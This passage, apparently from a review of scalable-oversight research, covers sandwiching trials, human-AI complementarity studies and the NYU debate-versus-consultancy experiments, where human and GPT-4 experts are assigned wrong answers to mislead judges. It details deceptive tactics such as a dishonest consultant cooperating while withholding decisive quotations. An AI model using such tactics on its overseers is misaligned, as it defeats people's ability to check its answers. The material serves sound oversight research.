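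A rough calculation shows how much that strategy could raise scores. If people knew the answers to 43% of MMLU questions and guessed the rest, getting a quarter of those right, they would score about 57% alone, as the participants did. If they replaced their guesses with the model's direct answers, and those were right 57% of the time, they would score about 76%, almost exactly what participants scored with the assistant. For QuALITY, the same calculation gives 72%, about five points below the actual score. Recchia and colleagues found no link between the length of a conversation and its result on QuALITY.

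The calculation overstates how well the strategy works, because people can't always tell which answers they know, and the questions they can't answer are probably harder than average for the model too. The reanalysis also doesn't show that questioning the model did any harm, since hard questions lead to longer conversations. Still, the MMLU result is weak evidence that people can detect a model's errors. The QuALITY result is stronger evidence, because participants had the story and could check what the assistant told them.

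The assistant also had no motive to mislead anyone. It made mistakes and sometimes went along with a participant's misunderstanding, but it was not defending an answer. The gain from the assistant was much larger than any in the NYU group's first study, but that doesn't show conversation works better than debate. The two experiments differed in participants, time limits and numbers of options, and every NYU judge faced one writer with a financial reason to deceive them. *LLM Wardens* (2026) describes a test closer to the danger that oversight is meant to address, in which a person talks to a possibly misaligned model while a second model watches and, after each turn, either privately advises the person or stays silent.

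### Putting a weaker model in the person's place

Experiments like this one usually take several weeks to set up, and a participant may need tens of minutes for a single question. A faster alternative, artificial sandwiching, replaces the non-expert with a weaker model. For example, a small chat model might judge a debate between two larger ones, or a model that can take in only short passages might question one that can read a whole book. Researchers could then try out a new technique in hours.

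Using a weaker model in place of the human participants saves time but loses some of what sandwiching was meant to teach. Researchers get no practice at working with people, and don't see the particular ways a model's behaviour departs from what people want. Two sizes of the same assistant may differ in ability but not in goals. If so, the weaker one should ask the stronger one for the answer and accept it, which involves no oversight. Experimenters can create a conflict by instructing the stronger model to mislead, as they do with one side in a debate, but then they can only test techniques in which models openly oppose each other.

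The substitution has nevertheless spread. *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (Engels, Baek and colleagues, 2025) even defines the field as weaker AI systems supervising stronger ones. *Steering LLMs via Scalable Interactive Oversight* (Zhou, Xi and colleagues, 2026) used the substitution in a sandwiching experiment on software design. A user with only a vague idea for a website had to get a model to write a professional requirements document. The researchers' system broke the job into a tree of small decisions and asked the user to select or rank options, or answer "don't know" or "don't care". With GPT-5 as the writer, the document met 67% of the intended requirements, up from 50% after free conversation.

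Zhou and colleagues also dropped the restriction to a fixed model and trained the system that asks the questions to avoid "don't care" replies. This training signal needs no expert. The share of requirements met rose slightly, from 52.7% to 53.6%. But another language model simulated the users in these tests, and it had the full list of requirements. The trial with real people had one non-expert and ten cases. The documents improved as that person answered more questions, but one person's results cannot show how well non-experts in general would do.

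### Later trials with people and stronger models

Three larger studies still used people as the non-experts and tested whether they could improve on a model that already outperformed them.

Recchia and colleagues came closest to repeating the Anthropic experiment. They recruited 192 people online and gave each four two-choice questions, on contract law, the law of evidence, medicine and Lojban, an invented language. Participants were unlikely to know anything about these subjects that the model didn't. The instructions taught them the earlier participants' tactics, including resets and true-or-false questions. Half also read the model's arguments for both answers before the conversation.

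In *Human-AI Complementarity*, Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025) at Google DeepMind had people check the accuracy of 1,918 sentences written by the company's Gemini models. An AI fact-checker rated every sentence. Its rating stood when its confidence was above 62%, and people decided the remaining 280 sentences. In *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, Xu, Dahmani and colleagues (2026) applied the same idea to OpenAI's GPT-5-mini, with more than 420 participants and questions from eight datasets, including the hard subset of QuALITY.

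| Study and task | People alone | Model alone | People and model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bowman and colleagues, MMLU | 57.2% | 65.6% | 75.4% |
| Bowman and colleagues, QuALITY | 48.6% | 66.9% | 76.8% |
| Recchia and colleagues, law, medicine and Lojban | 55% | 75% | 71% |
| Jain and colleagues, fact-checking | 80.6% | 87.7% | 91.3% |
| Xu and colleagues, eight datasets | 49.9% | 68.9% | 69.3% |

The figures for people alone in the last two rows are majority votes. None of the later studies found a gain over the model close to Anthropic's ten points. In Recchia and colleagues' study, people would have done better to accept the model's answer every time. This fits their explanation of the MMLU result, since answering what you know and accepting the model's answers to the rest gains nothing when you know very little. Some participants did catch errors. Of 72 conversations that ended in a correct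 answer to a question the model had previously got wrong, 40 succeeded because the participant drew out a contradiction or pieced the answer together from several replies. In another 20, the model gave the right answer this time.

More time and access to the web did not solve the problem. In a second experiment, 106 freelancers read GPT-4's answer to each of 48 questions and then researched it online for about 20 minutes. They were right 73% to 74% of the time, while the model was right 75% of the time. Ten people who did the research without seeing an AI answer scored 73%. Recchia and colleagues (2026) note in the published version of the paper that these results cover only simple techniques and provide little evidence about the prospects of scalable oversight in general.

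Xu and colleagues' figures show that people have little room to improve on a stronger model's answers. On QuALITY, GPT-5-mini scored 80.6%, while a majority vote of people scored 61.1%. Across all the datasets, the model was wrong and people were right on only 8.9% of questions. A perfect rule for choosing between their answers would have got all of those questions right, but the model's confidence poorly predicted which ones they were. The study was far too small to distinguish a gain of 0.4 points from chance.

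Jain and colleagues had more success because their fact-checker's confidence was fairly accurate. On the 280 sentences where its confidence was low, it was right only 60.5% of the time, compared with 71.3% for a majority vote of people without help. The researchers then tried nine ways of sharing the fact-checker's work with people. Showing its reasoning and verdict raised people's accuracy when the verdict was right and lowered it when the verdict was wrong, with no overall gain. Showing only its search results and selected quotations raised individual accuracy from 71.3% to 79.3% where the fact-checker was right, and did not reduce accuracy where it was wrong. The NYU judges had also benefited from quotations but not from arguments.

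The benefit did not last when Jain and colleagues went back to the same pool of raters, who by then had more practice. Unassisted accuracy on the full set had risen from 75.1% to 82.7%. The quotations no longer made a significant difference, and showing the fact-checker's full reasoning, verdict and confidence made raters less accurate than they were without help.

People have added more in some other settings. *AI, Take the Wheel* (2026) studied teams answering questions with AI partners. The teams got 81.7% right, compared with just over a third for people alone and about three quarters if the best AI on the team had been picked for each question. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026), novices with language models beat experts on several tests, but the best model alone scored higher still on most tests. The novices outscored every model on Humanity's Last Exam,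 a set of very difficult academic questions, with 27.8% against 21.1% for the best model.

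## The rules of a live debate over a hidden text

For its third set of debates, the NYU group no longer let the judge read the story. The debaters could read all of it, but the judge saw only their arguments and the short passages they quoted. The debates were live, so the judge could question both sides and keep the debate going. Michael and colleagues piloted the rules in autumn 2022, at first on themselves, and collected the debates between February and August 2023.

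### Questions and participants

The questions came from the hard subset of QuALITY and were about science fiction stories from Project Gutenberg. Each question had to require more than a sentence or two of context, and every untimed reader had to have answered it correctly. The debates used two of the four answer options, the correct one and the wrong one that untimed readers had most often named as the best distractor.

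These filters were rough, because Pang and colleagues had collected the ratings of context and distractors mainly as feedback for the question writers, and readers of the same story often disagreed. On a scale where 0 means chance agreement and 1 means complete agreement, agreement for the typical story was 0.12 on how much context a question needed and 0.21 on which distractor was best. Some of the chosen questions may therefore be answerable from a short passage.

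Fiction has the advantage that a judge can't already know the answer. In 91% of the debates, the judge began by giving each answer a probability between 45% and 55%.

The nineteen participants, all employed by NYU at the time, served as both debaters and judges. Twelve were undergraduates from the university's debate team with at least a year of competitive experience. Six were members of the research team, and the last was a master's student with six years of training in Jewish legal reasoning. Usually two or three people read each story and debated the questions about it, while the others judged. Nobody judged more than one question per story, because a judge would have entered the second debate with knowledge from the first.

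### A debate from start to finish

A debate goes as follows:

1. The organisers randomly assign one answer to debater A and the other to debater B. The judge reads the question and both answers, gives a starting probability for each, and may add some first thoughts.
2. Both debaters write opening statements at the same time, without seeing each other's.
3. The judge reads the statements, writes comments or questions, and updates the probabilities, which the debaters can see. The judge then either stops the debate or asks for another round.
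4. In each further round, A replies first and B replies after reading what A wrote. The judge sees the two replies together, and then repeats step 3.
5. When the judge stops, the latest probabilities become the final verdict. Everyone then learns the correct answer and fills in a feedback form.

The judge and the debaters can each use up to 750 characters per turn. Debaters can use up to 250 of those characters for verified quotations, which the software copies from the story and highlights in yellow. A side panel lists all the quotations in the order they appear in the story. Debaters can also retype lines from the story as ordinary text, but the judge has no guarantee that these are accurate.

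Debate needs some evidence that neither side can fake. Irving and colleagues argued, for example, that two people cannot usefully debate whether a hidden coin shows heads or tails if nobody ever reveals it. The verified quotations supply this evidence in small amounts. The stories averaged 27,700 characters, so the two debaters together could reveal at most 1.8% of a typical story per round.

The NYU group settled most of the details in its pilots. Simultaneous openings stop the first speaker from setting the terms of the debate, and they force the dishonest debater to invent a convincing account before seeing the honest one. Barnes and colleagues had worried about the first speaker's advantage in OpenAI's physics debates, where the honest side did worse when it could only attack the other side's framework. They made both debaters move simultaneously throughout. The NYU group switched to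 alternating replies after the openings because these stayed on a single thread and were easier for the judge to follow.

Alternating replies give B the last word in every round. Random assignment stops this from favouring honest or dishonest debaters overall, but the speaking order can still affect a single debate. One judge wondered whether B's case seemed better only because B had spoken after A. Dishonest debaters often took longer to write, so holding back A's reply until B's is ready prevents the judge from identifying them by their delays.

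The researchers also tried debates in which the judge said nothing and the debaters continued until both agreed to stop. Debaters couldn't tell whether they had answered an objection well enough, and their opponents could bait them into repeating old arguments. Nobody corrected the judges' basic misunderstandings. These debates often ended too early because the honest debater, who knew the story, overestimated how convincing the case was to a judge who didn't.

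Debaters did not always use the extra space when length limits were longer, but shorter limits sometimes made it hard to present a complete argument. The OpenAI team's structured debates had allowed only 250 characters for an argument and the claim it supported combined.

A debate about the story *The Cool War* shows what the judge's questions can achieve. The debaters disagreed about why Pashkov, a Russian spy, sold small arms to some Cubans. Debater A defended the correct answer, that he wanted to use the Cubans as scapegoats, and quoted a report that they claimed a "fat little Russian" had framed them. Debater B argued that he wanted the Cubans to cause trouble for the Americans, and quoted his remark that "We favor any disturbance close to the United States."

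The judge's confidence in the correct answer began at 50% and fell to 30%, partly because the judge had overlooked A's mention of the arms. The judge asked A to show that the fat little Russian was Pashkov, and confidence rose to 60% when A found a line in which Pashkov calls himself short and fat. Next, the judge asked A how the sale had led to the Cubans' arrest, and pressed B for the full conversation around the remark about America. A quoted the moment when Pashkov leaves an invoice, taken from the Cubans, in a stolen car. The passage the judge had demanded from B, the dishonest debater, supported A's case because it included Pashkov slipping that invoice into his pocket. The judge finished at 99% for the correct answer.

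### Why the score rewards honest probabilities

The judge's score for a debate is

log₂(*p*) − 0.05*t*,

where *p* is the final probability on the correct answer and *t* is the number of times the judge chose to continue. The best possible score is zero. The table shows the score before the deduction for length, along with the average that a judge would earn if the stated confidence were accurate.

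| Confidence in the chosen answer | Score if right | Score if wrong | Average if confidence is accurate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | −1.00 | −1.00 | −1.00 |
| 70% | −0.51 | −1.74 | −0.88 |
| 90% | −0.15 | −3.32 | −0.47 |
| 99% | −0.01 | −6.64 | −0.08 |

Suppose a judge believes that an answer is 70% likely to be correct. Reporting 70% earns −0.88 on average. Reporting 99% would earn half a point more than reporting 70% if the answer is correct but almost five points less if it is wrong, for an average of −2.00. Reporting 50% always earns −1. In general, a judge who believes the probability is *q* and reports *r* expects to score *q* log₂(*r*) + (1 − *q*) log₂(1 − *r*), minus the deduction for length. This is highest when *q*/*r* = (1 − *q*)/(1 − *r*), which is true only when *r* = *q*. Statisticians call a score with this property strictly proper. The deduction doesn't change this, because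 the number of rounds is already fixed when the judge reports a final probability.

Michael and colleagues say that judges also have no reason to misreport their beliefs to the debaters earlier in the debate, but this seems too strong. Only the final probabilities count towards the score, so a judge could exaggerate doubt in an early round without penalty to draw out a better argument.

The deduction keeps debates short. With no limit, the debaters could quote the entire story and eliminate the expertise gap. Quoting an average story at 500 characters a round would take around 55 rounds and lower the judge's score by about 2.8 points, so the judge would do better to guess.

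A judge who continues twice and stops at 90% scores log₂(0.9) − 0.10, or about −0.25, if right, and log₂(0.1) − 0.10, or about −3.42, if wrong. If such judges are right 90% of the time, they average −0.57. A judge who reported 50% without hearing any argument would score −1, so hearing the debate raises the expected score despite the 0.10 deducted for continuing.

The researchers set the deduction for each round at 0.05 by asking when a judge at 90% confidence should continue. If the judge's confidence is accurate, the average score is −0.469 at 90% and −0.402 at 92%. That gain of 0.067 exceeds the deduction, whereas a rise to 91% would gain only 0.033. A judge at 50% would need to move to about 63% for one answer or the other to make up for the deduction.

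This calculation treats the rise to 92% as certain, but a judge who confidently expected to reach 92% should already be there. A judge at 90% doesn't know whether the next round will raise or lower their confidence, and the round is valuable because it could do either. If it were equally likely to leave the judge at 98% or 82%, the expected gain would be 0.058, just enough to justify continuing.

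Judges still often stopped too early. The researchers suggest that they hadn't accounted for the time and effort that another round took. Judges also earned the same hourly wage whatever they scored, so the formula could influence them only through a leaderboard of average scores and an on-screen chart of what they would score if each answer proved correct.

The debaters also had leaderboards, one for honest debaters and one for dishonest ones. A debater's score was log₂ of the judge's final probability on that debater's answer. The score had no deduction for length, because a deduction would have given a debater who expected to lose a reason to argue badly and finish sooner.

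Scoring debaters by probability also addresses a concern in the 2018 proposal, where Irving and colleagues pointed out that when only winning counts, a debater who is behind gains from taking risks, which might include misleading the judge. A logarithmic score discourages such risks. A debater who is certain to leave the judge 30% confident in their answer scores −1.74, while one with an even chance of leaving the judge at 59% or 1% scores −3.70 on average, although the average probability is 30% in both cases.

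### Consultancy, the comparison condition

The experiment also included consultancy, a condition with only one expert, to find out what the second debater contributes. The judge sees the same two answers but talks only to this consultant, who is assigned the correct answer half the time. The consultant and the judge take turns until the judge stops, and the judge is scored as in a debate. The consultant can write 1,500 characters per turn, including 500 of verified quotation, so the judge can receive as much argument and evidence per round as from two debaters.

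OpenAI's team had originally planned a similar comparison, in which judges would read a single explanation of either the correct or the incorrect answer. Consultancy is harder for debate to beat because the judge can question the expert. Judges were right in 74% of consultancies, compared with 84% of debates.

Michael and colleagues designed consultancy as a worst case of RLHF. In both, one person evaluates what a single, better-informed expert produces and can't rely on the expert to be truthful. A model trained with RLHF may learn to mislead people as a side effect, while a consultant with the wrong answer does so on purpose. Consultants are assigned the wrong answer half the time, so a judge who always believes them is right 50% of the time, the same as a judge who guesses in a debate. A real chat model may be right much more often. The comparison therefore measures how much an opponent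 helps when an expert is willing to deceive, not how much more accurate debate would be than RLHF in ordinary use.

The judge in a consultancy has to find the missing evidence alone. A second judge considered the question about Pashkov with only a dishonest consultant, who argued that Pashkov wanted to cause trouble for the Americans. Over 11 rounds, the judge asked for evidence for the other answer, a summary of the plot, and the first and last 500 characters of the story. The consultant cooperated and mentioned the Cubans' arrest, but never quoted the line about framing them or the line where Pashkov leaves the invoice. The judge suspected that the consultant was hiding something, but finished with 60% on the wrong answer. After deductions, that scores below −1.8, much worse than giving each answer 50% at the start.

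Participants met regularly to discuss consultancies and debates that had gone wrong, once everyone had finished with the story. They found that it might not work for judges to ask for evidence for the other answer, because a dishonest consultant could say there was none. It was better to ask for evidence against the other answer, or to describe how that answer could be true and make the consultant disprove it. Judges could also ask for the text on either side of a quotation, or for passages from parts of the story that the consultant had not mentioned.

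In a consultancy about the story *Muck Man*, the judge reached the correct answer by asking for text the consultant had left out. The question was whether the main benefit of becoming a "changeling", a person whose body has been adapted to life on another planet, was superhuman powers or efficient labour and a shorter prison sentence. The answer key gave the second. Each quotation carried numbers marking its position in the story, so the judge could see the gaps and ask the consultant to fill them. The consultant quoted the words on either side of one gap but left out the middle. When the judge insisted, the consultant supplied the missing words, "hardly anyone wanted to become a changeling". The judge soon settled on the correct answer with 90% confidence, after nine rounds. Michael and colleagues selected these transcripts because they were interesting, and describe this success as not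 typical of consultancies.

### Changes from the 2018 proposal

In the version of debate that Irving and colleagues proposed, the agents choose their own answers and may choose the same one, so neither has to lie. But if two human debaters both chose the correct answer, the experiment couldn't test whether the judge could detect a false one. The NYU group therefore assigned the answers, as Irving and colleagues did in the 2018 paper's test with images.

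In Irving and colleagues' 2018 proposal, the judge reads a finished debate and picks a winner. They also suggested asking for the judge's opinion during the debate, to check whether it was converging. In the NYU debates, the judges' opinions and questions shaped what the debaters said next. The NYU judges also weighed the whole transcript, whereas OpenAI's later rules had narrowed each debate to one disputed claim. Anthropic (2023) describes the same whole-transcript judging in a research agenda drawn up with NYU, but the trials it reports gave each debater only one statement, because the language models in its earlier attempts had not stayed coherent over several rounds. Judging the whole transcript should make debate less fragile, but it makes some questions extremely laborious to settle and may make others impossible to settle.

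Michael and colleagues also departed from Irving and colleagues' proposal on lying, asking the NYU judges only to estimate which answer the question writer had marked as correct. Irving and colleagues wanted judges to punish misleading statements once an opponent had exposed them, even if the debate then failed to answer the question. If lies are easier to refute than the truth, perfect debaters facing such a judge would never lie. But people misread stories, and a judge who can't see the text may be unable to tell who is lying.

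This instruction gave judges a goal even when the question was faulty. One question asked for two doctors' specialties and offered "Blood, Brain" or "Unknown". In the story, they practised medicine and surgery, so neither option was right. Debater A quoted the relevant line, admitted the problem, and argued about what the question writer might have been thinking. The judge put 60% on "Unknown", the official answer.

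Letting judges decide how to treat lies also let the researchers see what standards would develop. Judges usually turned strongly against anyone they caught in an obvious lie, though nobody had told them to. In *Empirical Progress on Debate*, Michael (2024) proposed making such standards part of training. Judges would accept arguments only from debaters who are clearly acting in good faith, and opponents would help expose those who aren't.

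Punishing debaters for lying can still lead to the wrong answer. In a debate about the story *Stalemate in Space*, the correct answer was that Perat, a high official, trusted a woman named Evelyn because she had fooled him. The honest debater, who was defending this answer, lied about the plot and insisted that a different woman had shot Evelyn's father. The dishonest debater quoted passages to show that Evelyn and Perat had been alone on the balcony at the time. The judge found this more convincing and put 99% on the wrong answer. A rule making any debater caught lying lose automatically would have produced the same verdict.

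## What the 2023 debates found and how firm the result is

The nineteen participants, twelve of them from the NYU debate team, completed 413 sessions under four conditions. People argued in two of the conditions, and in the other two GPT-4, then OpenAI's leading model, took their place as debater or consultant. The judges were always people. Michael and colleagues report these averages:

| | Human debate | Human consultancy | GPT-4 debate | GPT-4 consultancy |
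|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sessions | 154 | 96 | 87 | 76 |
| Judge accuracy | 84% | 74% | 78% | 80% |
| Rounds | 2.7 | 4.0 | 3.8 | 4.2 |
| Judge's score | −0.89 | −1.24 | −1.20 | −1.16 |
| Calibration error | 0.11 | 0.17 | 0.16 | 0.17 |
| New quotation per round, out of 500 characters | 362 | 402 | 127 | 169 |

With people arguing, a second expert went with a ten-point gain in accuracy. With GPT-4 arguing, it made no detectable difference.

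Judges could not expect to reach 100% accuracy because some official answers were doubtful. After each debate, the debaters, who could read the whole story, rated the official answer. They called it a toss-up about 10% of the time and thought it wrong about 3% of the time. Counting each toss-up as half right, Michael and colleagues estimated the maximum expected accuracy at about 92.5%. Judges of human debates came within 8.5 percentage points of that maximum after seeing, on average, 3.5% of the story.

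Human debates were also shorter than consultancies. The paper gives their length as 68% of a consultancy's, measured in rounds. Two debaters together wrote more per round than one consultant, so the difference in total text was much smaller, with roughly 3,600 characters in a debate and 4,000 in a consultancy. The difference in quoted text was larger, since consultants revealed 5.8% of the story.

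The scores look worse than the accuracy figures. A judge who reports 50% at the start and stops immediately scores −1, and only human debate did better than that on average. Judges in human consultancies were right almost three times in four, yet they averaged −1.24, worse than if they had never asked a question. The deduction for length explains part of this. But a judge who had reported 74% for their preferred answer in every consultancy would have averaged about −1 after that deduction, so judges also lost points by being too sure of wrong answers.

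To measure calibration error, Michael and colleagues sorted the final verdicts into ten-point bands of confidence, compared the stated confidence in each band with the share of correct verdicts, and averaged the gaps. Human debate had the smallest error, but the other conditions had fewer sessions, and small samples tend to inflate this statistic. In the probabilities from every round, judges with less than 90% confidence were too cautious in human debates and too confident in human consultancies. Above 90%, they were too confident in every condition. Judges who finished human debates with at least 95% confidence were right 88% of the time.

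That last figure matters because the method is meant to produce answers people can rely on. In his 2023 talk, Bowman called the overall result both reassuring and worrying. The students had come in several hours a week for several months and had discussed at length how to judge carefully, yet the judge was still confident in the wrong answer on 6% or 7% of the questions.

### Why GPT-4 was easier to catch

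Dishonest human consultants fooled the judge 40% of the time. About half of the consultants were honest and judges were right in 74% of all consultancies, so they must have been right in roughly 88% of the sessions with an honest one. The pattern was reversed with GPT-4, as judges were right 87% of the time when it defended the wrong answer and 74% of the time when it defended the correct one.

When habryka (2023), in *Debate helps supervise human experts [Paper]* shared the study on a forum for AI alignment research, the discussion turned to why the 40% was so low, since a consultant who refused to talk would seemingly leave the judge guessing and win half the time. Michael answered that the judge can see which answer the consultant is defending, so refusing to talk would look dishonest and the judge could pick the other answer. A dishonest consultant therefore has to keep cooperating while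 steering the judge away from the evidence that matters.

Human debaters could defend a wrong answer without revealing that it was wrong, but GPT-4 mostly could not, even though its instructions included the rules, two example transcripts and an order never to concede. Participants learned to ask it for a summary of the plot or its view of the other answer. When GPT-4 was defending the wrong answer, it might respond by revealing the correct one. It was harder to confirm that GPT-4 was honest, because although a clumsy lie told the judge a great deal, a judge who caught no lie was left with some doubt about whether the next question would have exposed one.

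The researchers ran the question about Pashkov, the Russian spy who sold arms to the Cubans, under all four conditions. With human debaters, the judge finished at 99% for the correct answer, and with a dishonest human consultant, at 60% for the wrong one. In the GPT-4 debate, the dishonest side repeated a line about favouring "any disturbance close to the United States" in all seven rounds. The honest side argued from the start that Pashkov had framed the Cubans by leaving an invoice in a stolen car. It later quoted a line about the invoice, but never the Cubans' complaint that a fat little Russian had framed them. The dishonest side quoted the same line about the invoice and claimed it showed Pashkov making trouble for the Americans. The judge wrote that the debate was now circular and stopped at 65% for the correct answer.

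An honest GPT-4 consultant did better on the same question. The judge told it to pretend to be a debater for the other side, and the best evidence it could find was the line about disturbances. After three rounds, the judge gave the correct answer a 99% probability.

GPT-4's main weakness as a debater was its use of the text. It quoted less than half as much new text per round as human debaters did, and 35% of what it quoted in debates repeated earlier quotations, compared with 3% for humans. Judges rated how well the two sides responded to each other at 1.6 out of 5 in GPT-4 debates and 2.5 in human debates.

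Moving from weak debaters (GPT-4) to strong ones (people) raised accuracy in debate from 78% to 84% and lowered it in consultancy from 80% to 74%. Michael and colleagues conclude that if this pattern held as models improved, debate would become more valuable just as ordinary supervision became less so. But neither change is statistically significant. The argument depends on the difference between the two changes, which is about 12 points with a standard error of about eight. GPT-4 also differed from the students in more than skill, and Michael and colleagues acknowledge that its training to be helpful and honest may have made it an unusually poor liar. The comparison does show that a test of debate needs a capable dishonest side, because consultancy looks safer than it is without one.

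### Where judges went wrong

The researchers read every human session that ended in the wrong answer and labelled the causes, often more than one per session. The percentages correspond to 24 debates and 25 consultancies.

| Cause of the mistake | Debates | Consultancies |
|---|---|---|
| Honest side did not use important evidence | 46% | 20% |
| Judge overlooked a clear argument from the honest side | 38% | 20% |
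| Dishonest side played to the judge's false intuition | 29% | 24% |
| Judge stopped after one round | 25% | 8% |
| Honest side did not respond to its opponent | 21% | 0% |
| Question or official answer was faulty | 13% | 4% |
| Judge could not get key evidence from a dishonest consultant | none | 52% |

These are shares of the mistakes, and judges made mistakes more often in consultancies. Judges overlooked a clear argument in 9 of 154 debates (about 6%) and 5 of 96 consultancies (about 5%), so it would be wrong to conclude from the shares that debate made them less attentive.

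The two formats differ mainly when evidence is withheld. Withheld evidence contributed to 13 of the 25 mistakes in consultancies, where there was no opponent to point out the missing passage. If judges had got those 13 sessions right, their accuracy in consultancy would have been about 88%, slightly above their accuracy in debate. The entire advantage of debate could therefore come from the opponent's ability to reveal what a dishonest expert leaves out. Michael and colleagues expect the problem to grow when the source is longer or the expert is better at hiding evidence.

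The most common problem in the 24 debates that judges got wrong was that the honest side failed to use a good passage it had available, which happened in 11 of them. Michael and colleagues find this encouraging because more skilled debaters should make this mistake less often, though they point out that such debaters would also lie better. The researchers labelled only the sessions that judges got wrong, so the table excludes debates in which the dishonest side missed its best argument and lost. Those debates count as successes for debate. Such misses are hard to find, since someone would have to invent the better lie and guess whether the judge would have believed it.

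Early stopping looks easier to fix. One debate concerned *The Avenger*, a story whose narrator, Robert, kills a man. The judge had to decide whether Robert felt torn about the killing or was completely persuaded by cold logic. The honest debater quoted the opening scene, where a tear runs down Robert's cheek. The opponent quoted a later speech in which Robert calls himself a being of logic. The question was about the opening scene, but the judge objected that the honest debater relied on early passages. The judge put 70% on cold logic and stopped there, writing that there was "likely to be no follow up". One more round would have let the honest debater point out the misunderstanding.

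Of the 24 debates that judges got wrong, six ended after a single round, and in another two the judge switched sides and stopped before anyone could reply to the new reasoning. Michael and colleagues suggest requiring an extra round in both situations, or rewarding accuracy more heavily. These changes may well help, but the count of failures alone doesn't establish that, because judges also stopped early when the answer was plain. It would be more useful to compare the accuracy of short and long debates.

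Michael and colleagues saw little sign of obfuscated arguments, a problem in OpenAI's earlier physics debates. These are long chains of reasoning in which neither debater can locate the error. Their debaters could settle many disputes by quoting a line from the story, which the physics debaters could not do. The results are therefore little evidence of how often obfuscated arguments would arise in subjects where nobody can quote the answer from a text.

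### The ten-point gap under scrutiny

Michael and colleagues compared human debate with human consultancy using a test that treats every session as independent, and obtained p = 0.04. If the two were equally accurate, a gap at least this large would appear by chance about one time in 25. A 95% confidence interval for the gap, computed from the rounded figures, runs from about 0 to 20 percentage points. The data are therefore almost as compatible with a negligible benefit as with one that would cut the error rate by far more than half.

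The result is also close to the conventional threshold of 0.05. Judges gave 24 wrong verdicts in 154 debates and 25 in 96 consultancies. One more wrong verdict in debate would have raised p to about 0.06, and one fewer in consultancy would have raised it to about 0.07. It matters little which side of 0.05 p falls on, but a result that a single verdict could have moved across the threshold should not carry much weight on its own.

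The sessions were not truly independent, since the same people judged many of them. An appendix allows for this with a model in which the probability that judge *j* is right under condition *s* is

σ(β₀ + β*ₛ* + *uⱼ* + *uₛⱼ*).

Here σ turns log-odds into a probability, β₀ sets the level for human debate, and β*ₛ* is the shift for each other condition. The two *u* terms represent a judge's overall skill and that judge's skill under a particular condition. The estimates are 1.8 for β₀ and −0.7 for the shift to human consultancy. A typical judge would thus be right about 86% of the time in debate (σ(1.8) = 0.86) and 75% of the time in consultancy (σ(1.8 − 0.7) = 0.75). The gap remains nearly the same size, with p = 0.0487.

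Differences between judges mattered most when GPT-4 was the consultant. The statistical model's estimates imply that a judge one standard deviation below average would then be right barely half the time, while one equally far above average would be right about 97% of the time. Evidently only some judges had learned how to question GPT-4, although 76 sessions are too few to measure well how much judges differed.

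Sessions also shared stories, with almost three human debates per story on average. If some stories had been much easier to judge than others, verdicts would have varied less within a story than across the whole set. Michael and colleagues found hardly any sign of this. In human debates, the variance was 0.15 within stories and 0.13 overall. The check is crude, with two or three verdicts per story, but it gives no reason to think that a few easy stories produced the result.

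The difference in timing is harder to dismiss. Debates began in February 2023, but the researchers devised consultancy only in June and added GPT-4 in July, while participants joined and left. The statistical model includes judges but not dates. The resulting bias could favour either format. People had months of practice judging debates before they met their first consultant, which would favour debate. But they were also experienced judges by the time they started on consultancy, and the group was by then holding regular meetings devoted mainly to consultancy and GPT-4, which would favour consultancy. Running both formats from the start, with judges allocated at random, would have removed this doubt.

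A commenter in the forum discussion thought the paper oversold its results. They noted that only one pair among the four conditions differed significantly, at p = 0.04, and said they had not checked whether the researchers corrected for multiple comparisons. They thought the headline result amounted to very little and that the paper called it promising because of academic incentives. They were glad someone had run the study, and had expected a larger effect even though they were not enthusiastic about debate.

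The commenter's statistical objection was valid. Michael replied that the group had made no correction for multiple comparisons. Four conditions allow six pairwise comparisons, and the strictest standard adjustment would require a p-value below about 0.008. He argued that human debate against human consultancy had always been the main comparison, the one where the group expected a difference, so it needed no correction for the other five. This is reasonable, but the consultancy condition did not exist when the first debates took place, so the group cannot have fixed the comparison before it began collecting data.

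The charge of spin is weaker. The same group had published two failures and stated in both titles that debate does not help. Michael also gave reasons to expect a small effect even if debate works. Each debate took about two hours of people's time, which kept the sample small. The experts' only advantage over the judges was access to a story that takes half an hour to read. And a persistent judge can learn a lot by questioning a lone consultant, so consultancy was hard to beat.

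Michael and David Rein, another of the paper's authors, added that many of the mistakes in debates were careless. The two had judged 36 human debates between them and got every one right. Rein guessed that more careful judges could bring accuracy to at least 90%, and according to the paper, the better half of the judges had already reached that level. But judges picked for their high scores will always have a higher average than the whole group. Michael and Rein had also helped to design the experiment and knew its pitfalls better than most. Without their 36 debates, the accuracy of the remaining judges was about 80%. Comparing that figure directly with the 74% for consultancy would be unfair, because the two also judged other conditions, where Michael said they did comparatively worse. Still, it suggests that the 84% for debate depended partly on having two of the researchers among the judges.

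Other findings from the experiment are more certain. Human debates took fewer rounds than sessions in any other condition (p < 0.0001), and the judges' low opinion of GPT-4's replies is even more certain. The participants also agreed that human consultancies felt considerably harder to judge, because they could never tell whether the consultant was lying or holding something back.

The best evidence for the accuracy result is a separate study, *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, which used the same dataset with language models as debaters. Its human judges were also more accurate with debate than with consultancy. In a later talk, Michael cited this agreement as support but warned that his own group's result came from a single domain.

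### What changed after the two failures

In 2022, the NYU group found no benefit from written arguments on questions from the same dataset, but it changed nearly everything else about the experiment for 2023.

| | 2022 debates | 2023 debates |
|---|---|---|
| What the judge could read | The whole story, for 90 seconds or five minutes | Passages that the debaters quoted |
| Length | One or two rounds | As many rounds as the judge wanted |
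| Judge's role in the exchange | None | Asked questions and stated probabilities |
| Comparison condition | The story and both writers' quotations | One consultant, dishonest half the time |
| Judges | Workers hired online | Experienced debaters and researchers, with regular feedback |

Michael and colleagues discuss three of these changes, and suspect that hiding the story forced judges to rely on the debaters, that leaving the length open discouraged debaters from making claims they couldn't defend, and that the judge's questions drew out more useful answers. Bowman partly anticipated this in April 2022, when he wrote that debates with several turns would probably be more forgiving, especially if the judge could influence their course.

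The new comparison condition may matter as much as any of these. In 2022, Parrish and colleagues tested whether arguments help someone who already has the story and the quotations that both sides selected. The 2023 experiment tested whether a second expert helps someone who would otherwise depend on one. A second expert contributes quotations as well as arguments, so debate could fail the first test and pass the second without working any better. The 2022 judges had benefited from quotations, and the most common cause of error in the 2023 consultancies was a missing quotation. Both sets of results are consistent with debate helping mainly because each side reveals passages that the other would leave out.

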